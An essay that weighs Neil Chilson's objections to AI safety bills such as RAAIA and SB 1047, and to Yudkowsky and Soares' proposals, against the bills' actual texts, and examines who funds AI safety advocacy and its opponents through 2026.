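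The third dispute was over how long the administrator could act without the president. Chilson said he could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority, while Green-Lowe said the emergency powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. Neither quoted the clause, and Mowshowitz's commentary covers only the president's emergency of up to a year. Both figures could be right if an order could last six months but needed the president's approval after two, in which case Chilson left out an important check. Even by Green-Lowe's account, one appointed official could have shut down an industry for two months without the president's approval.

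### SB 1047 and proving a negative

Chilson thought SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, was milder than RAAIA but could have "a similarly authoritarian effect". It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, in its early versions, any model that performed about as well as those. Chilson considered this anti-competitive because a company that matched the leaders with a smaller model would still be subject to the rules. Mowshowitz replied that the bill was about dangerous abilities, and that computing power was only the best available way to estimate them. Chilson later complained that SB 53 went easier on smaller companies, which is more consistent with Mowshowitz's reply than with Chilson's own earlier objection.

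Chilson's main charge was that developers would have to "prove a negative to a hostile regulator before proceeding", by showing that their product could never cause critical damage. The bill set a lower standard. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised it as requiring a written safety protocol, ready before training, that gave "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose "an unreasonable risk of critical harms". Those harms included weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cost at least $500 million.

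Still, developers would have had to give this assurance about a model that did not yet exist, using tests that nobody had agreed on. Chilson counted more than 30 variations of "reasonable" in the bill and thought the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, would decide what the word meant. He expected "AI doomers" to staff the office and said it could block research proposals. According to Mowshowitz, the office would issue guidance and process certifications but would have no power to enforce the law or stop a release. The state attorney general would enforce it by suing, so a court would decide what "reasonable" meant.

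Wiener and his colleagues then amended the bill to address much of this criticism. The new standard was reasonable care, which required developers to behave sensibly but not to guarantee anything about the model. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that this is the default standard in common law and that "no one ever has to 'prove' anything". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* adds that reasonable care already applied to AI developers under existing tort law. It describes the most important change as a limit on the attorney general, who could now sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models replaced the office that Chilson had feared.

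Other parts of the bill gave better grounds for his charge. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the bill would have required cloud companies to monitor their customers' AI development, which led to worries about surveillance and about competitors having to share business information.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September for a different reason from Chilson's. He argued in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

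The laws that followed SB 1047, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, rely on disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that they bind only developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed duties on computing providers and auditors.

### Eight chips and airstrikes

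Yudkowsky and Soares want far stricter controls than either bill would impose, because they expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. Under their plan, as Chilson summarises it in Reason, governments would monitor powerful computers, make AI research a crime and forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight. An international coalition would destroy data centres that violated the ban, through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares say most people would hardly notice a difference in their daily lives.

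Chilson calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". He argues that a complete ban on research into a general-purpose technology, with armed international bodies to enforce it, would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. He adds that people would lose a technology that already improves health and productivity.

Eight chips fill one standard AI server, so the limit would not affect ordinary households, but many universities and small companies would need official oversight to do work that is now routine. Making research a crime goes further, since it restricts what scientists may study as well as what companies may build. States already accept inspections of nuclear material because the danger is so great, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is more dangerous. Someone who shared their near-certainty about extinction could accept these measures while disliking them, but a person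 who thinks the risk is about 1 percent would need to know whether a milder law could achieve most of the same reduction in risk.

Chilson adds that describing AI development as certain death for everyone "risks inviting acts of terrorism". He acknowledges that the book warns against such violence, but notes that the warning is a two-sentence footnote, which argues that violence would not work. Chilson names no attack that the book inspired. A state enforcing a treaty also differs from a person attacking a laboratory, although a desperate reader might ignore the difference.

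In his 2024 article, Chilson said that Yudkowsky had "notoriously called on the U.S. to bomb 'rogue' data centers" and to threaten nuclear war against countries that did not halt AI research. He was referring to Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay in Time. The claim about bombing is accurate, since Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the international agreement he proposed. The claim about nuclear war is overstated. Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs, which is different from threatening to start a war. He was also writing about large clusters of chips, not all AI research. Chilson's 2026 wording, "even risking nuclear war", is more accurate.

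### Approval beforehand or penalties afterwards

Chilson would let developers release models without permission and rely on general tort law if somebody gets hurt. He says RAAIA and SB 1047 rest on a "presumption of guilt". Mowshowitz comes close to accepting that description of RAAIA. He writes that criminal courts give defendants several chances to appeal because their priority is to protect the innocent. With dangerous AI, he thinks the priority should be never to approve a model by mistake, and he complains that RAAIA gave companies too many chances to overturn a refusal. The two men disagree about whether it is worse to approve a dangerous model or to refuse a safe one, and the answer depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do.

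Penalties after the fact deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, and if the harm is extinction, nobody will be left to sue. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society would gain from spending almost that much to remove the risk. But the company can lose no more than the $50 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is only $50 million.

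The speed at which threats could develop is another reason to act early. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the decision a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities leap ahead.

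These arguments justify acting before harm occurs, but they don't show that a permit is the best way to do it. Officials who review a model need to know which tests predict danger, and RAAIA left most of the criteria to the agency. Delay also harms people, as Chilson's newsletter argued from the history of drug approval. RAAIA would also have allowed the agency to require insurance, which Mowshowitz welcomed. Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for risk in advance, although no insurer could cover the worst cases.

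The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) kept permits in its next draft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, but gave outside experts a larger role. Independent auditors would certify a developer's safeguards, and a federal office would review the audits before issuing a deployment permit. CAIP's *Model Legislation* (2025) calls this "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity.

Emergency powers are a separate issue from permits, since even someone who opposes permits may want the government to be able to stop an AI system that is about to cause a disaster. Mowshowitz asked critics of RAAIA what they would have the president do in that case. He argued that the government already had this power in practice, and that writing it into law was better than using it under another name.

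Events in 2026 gave his argument some support. On June 2 President Trump signed the order on AI testing that Chilson praised for rejecting mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ending public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The center argues that this and other steps amount to a licensing regime. Officials cut off access to leading models without any of the powers in RAAIA, but also without its review panels or its one-year limit on emergencies.

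## Who pays for AI safety advocacy and what that shows

Chilson called RAAIA and SB 1047 products of one radical faction and attributed the faction's reach partly to its money. He wrote in Reason in 2024 that "AI doomers have hundreds of millions of E.A. dollars in backing" and that both bills and their backers were "closely tied to E.A. and longtermist funding and organizations". He gave no source for the total and cited no grant to either bill's backers.

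The only donor Chilson named was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. According to Chilson, Bankman-Fried "claimed his cryptocurrency scams were his Machiavellian plots" to supply effective-altruist organisations with tens of millions of dollars, partly through his own Future Fund. Bankman-Fried did say that he was making money to give it away, but he pleaded not guilty, so he is unlikely to have claimed that he was running scams for charity. FTX collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before either bill appeared, so he was not paying for the campaign that Chilson attacked, though his earlier gifts may have helped some groups to grow.

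Chilson makes the milder claim in his 2026 review that Yudkowsky's ideas about AI safety are "highly influential among tech philanthropists". His newsletter's 2026 article against an FDA for AI does not mention donors.

### Where the grants go

The main effective-altruist funder of this work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. By that estimate, donors gave AI safety roughly $450 million to $750 million in 2024. If Chilson meant the whole field, his figure of "hundreds of millions" was correct and may have been low.

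Much of that money does not pay for the activities he objects to. Coefficient Giving lists examples of its grants, and many are technical:

- Cybench, a Stanford test of how well AI models can hack, which evaluators run before companies release new models.
- Redwood Research, which designs safeguards meant to keep working even if a model tries to get around them.
- Theorem, which develops ways to prove mathematically that AI-written code does what it should.

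Chilson's newsletter supports voluntary testing and technical standards, and both depend on work like this.

Other grants fund work closer to government. Coefficient Giving has paid the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security to study controls built into AI chips. In 2022 it also set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of Horizon, a programme that places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* uses almost the same phrase as Chilson, "hundreds of millions of EA dollars", to describe the funding of a network of such staffers. One researcher told Politico that the network pushed lawmakers to focus on existential risk by sheer repetition.

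The total is hard to divide between these uses. Longterm Wiki's page *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, and that Moskovitz and Tuna have given about $336 million to AI safety in total. The second figure is rough at best. It is listed there as 12 percent of their giving, but it is only about 8 percent of the $4 billion reported on the same page.

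A former CAIP employee estimated that advocacy gets less than 3 percent of AI safety funding, which would have been at most $14 million to $23 million in 2024. Tax law is one reason the share is small. American charities that offer donors a tax deduction may do only limited lobbying. Groups with more freedom to lobby cannot offer the deduction, and many foundations cannot give to them. Donors who want to influence AI policy therefore find it easier to fund reports than lobbying.

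### CAIP runs out of money

CAIP, which wrote RAAIA, was one of the few groups that openly asked Congress for strong legislation against catastrophic risk. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staffers, organised eight briefings and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. It closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money.

Chilson was right that CAIP had ties to longtermist donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supported it more than once. But if RAAIA had been the programme of a movement with hundreds of millions of dollars, one would expect the movement to have given CAIP, which wrote it, enough money to keep operating.

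CAIP's closure has other explanations, though. The group hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lost two founding members early on. A donor could have liked the bill and still doubted the management. Funders also worried that advocacy might backfire by making AI safety a partisan issue or locking in a bad law, so they demanded more of advocacy groups than of research groups. After the closure, the same former employee knew of no other advocacy group still drafting legislation as ambitious as CAIP's.

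Some people who fear extinction have the opposite complaint to Chilson's. In forum discussions, they accuse Open Philanthropy of refusing to fund people who want to stop the AI companies. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a post on a rationalist forum, argues that the funder misjudged how soon superintelligence would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin, and that these mistaken beliefs "were in control of funding".

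### Yudkowsky, the donors and the laboratories

The forum dispute helps test Chilson's claim about Yudkowsky's influence. Yudkowsky did much to develop the theoretical argument for catastrophic risk, which Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, says it has long found convincing. But his remedy, a worldwide halt, has influenced the donor much less, judging by its grants for benchmarks, courses and code verification.

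Chilson also writes in Reason that Yudkowsky "may have accelerated the AI development he now condemns", and gives two reasons. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, met their first big funder at an event held by MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. And Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says Yudkowsky got him interested in artificial general intelligence. Landau-Taylor (2025) goes further in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, arguing that activists who feared AI have only sped it up.

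Nobody can say whether DeepMind would have found another investor, so Chilson's caution is sensible. Donors are a clearer case than Yudkowsky because they put in money. Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in May 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in the company. People who thought AI might be catastrophic helped fund a company that builds it, hoping it would be more careful than its rivals. This may have been a mistake, but it doesn't show whether their fears were wrong.

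### Larger totals from other critics

Critics other than Chilson have made broader claims about the money. In November 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and culture who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

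Weiss-Blatt says the total exceeds $1 billion. In a post on X, reproduced in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she starts from two earlier summaries of public data, which came to $500 million and $883 million. Neither included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it gives about $1.2 billion or $1.5 billion (she rounds the lower figure to $1.1 billion), so one organisation accounts for more than half of the lower total. These totals also count what organisations received, which can be far more than they spent on persuading the public. To show that distrust is manufactured, Sacks would need evidence that people would worry much less about AI without the spending.

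The largest figures come from *The $43 Billion Machine*, published in late April 2026 by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. It says effective-altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have "deployed" $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Grants from Coefficient Giving account for $3.9 billion, or two-thirds, of the $5.9 billion.

That $3.9 billion appears to cover every cause Coefficient Giving supports. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes the funder as a major force in global public health and animal welfare. The Next Web reported that it was on course to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Grants for work such as malaria prevention do not fund AI advocacy, even if the donor also worries about AI. The Bull Moose Project also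 counts money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, both prominent Democratic donors.

KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. These pledges are even less like a lobbying budget, because their value will depend on the share price and the founders could spend the money on almost anything.

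The Bull Moose Project describes the money inconsistently. The report's summary says that 99.8 percent of $611 million in political giving went to Democrats. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti applies that percentage only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The release also says that the whole $6 billion supported Democrats and left-wing causes, which would make animal welfare and global health left-wing causes.

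The report has political ties of its own. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. It also criticises the New York Post for covering the report with a quotation from the head of Build American AI, an industry-backed campaign group, without telling readers who paid for it.

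### Both sides buy into the 2026 elections

Build American AI belongs to Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The super PAC raised $125 million in 2025, and its donors include investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, investor Ron Conway and AI company Perplexity. Build American AI started a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. Pixel Envy cites a Wired report that marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message about the threat from Chinese AI.

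Public First, a group on the other side, planned to raise at least $50 million and to support candidates of both parties through two super PACs. It does not have to name its donors. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the same operation, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

Individuals also gave directly to candidates. Anthropic's employees gave more to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, two Democrats running for Congress, than to any other candidates. Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Staff at Coefficient Giving and Redwood Research also donated to them, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

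Leading the Future began with far more money than the safety committees, but its advantage did not last. It reported no new donations between July and September 2026. Less than three weeks before the November elections, Hashim and Irwin (2026) judged in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the safety committees had become the major funding force. Curi's Axios article, *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026), reported a similar surge.

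By 2026, advocates of AI safety had much more political money than when Chilson first complained about their funding, but some of the new money came from an AI company. Chilson warns in his newsletter that approval rules favour large firms, which can afford the lawyers. If he is right, Anthropic may profit from some of the rules its allies support. The companies and investors behind Leading the Future also have a commercial interest, but in fewer rules.

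### Money on Chilson's side

Chilson has himself overseen policy grants, at Charles Koch's Stand Together. *About Neil* says he worked there to "foster an environment that encourages innovation". So he helped a wealthy man's network fund a view of how governments should treat technology.

Nick Beckstead has had a similar career on the opposite side. He spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, then led the Secure AI Project, which lobbies for AI safety laws. Both men probably held their views before anyone paid them to act on them, since donors tend to hire people who already agree with them.

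Chilson now works for the Abundance Institute, which is also a nonprofit that argues for particular policies, so its donors matter as much as CAIP's did. If Tallinn's support is a reason to doubt CAIP's assessment of the risks, then Koch's support for Stand Together is a reason to doubt the work Chilson did there.

### Conflicts of interest, coordination and truth

The funding does show conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and its largest partner, Good Ventures, provide a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. It also acknowledges that a policy group's sources of money affect the group's influence. A researcher who depends on such a funder has a reason not to criticise it. One of Politico's sources, who thought effective altruists were distorting the debate, asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding.

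Another example is SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that its main funder is Tallinn, an observer on Anthropic's board, and that an Anthropic researcher advises it on its rating method. The article concedes that SaferAI's three downgrades suggest it is not simply being friendly, but argues that SaferAI should still have to disclose the arrangement.

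Some of these conflicts push donors away from the policies Chilson fears. A worldwide halt to frontier AI would destroy much of Anthropic's value, so anyone who owns its shares has a financial reason to oppose one. Despite this, Tallinn has funded groups that want to restrict AI development.

There is also evidence of small-scale coordination. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) describes lobbying by two groups, Encode AI and Beckstead's Secure AI Project, in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. In Nebraska they hired the same law firm within days of each other and spent nearly $50,000 between January and mid-March. In each state, Republican legislators introduced a bill that would make AI companies publish safety plans. Encode AI gave $10,000 to the Utah sponsor's campaign days before he introduced his bill.

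This is how allied lobbyists usually behave. It supports Chilson's view that organised groups are behind some of the bills, but it doesn't show that one faction directs them. Encode AI's founder said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, not from the donors Weiss-Blatt lists. The bills were also much milder than RAAIA.

The funding cannot show whether the arguments are true, and Chilson does not say that it can. His review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attacks the book's reasoning, which readers can check without knowing who paid for the book. The same is true of his own work. RAAIA's clause on the Congressional Review Act, for example, was a loophole regardless of who paid the person who noticed it.

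Funding matters more when people judge a view by how many experts hold it. Suppose a hundred researchers are evenly divided over whether AI could cause extinction, and a donor pays 20 of the worried ones to write about it full time. Nearly all the papers will then come from worried researchers, though opinion in the field has not changed. A legislator who counted the papers would overestimate how many researchers are worried, even if every author was honest and every paper was sound.
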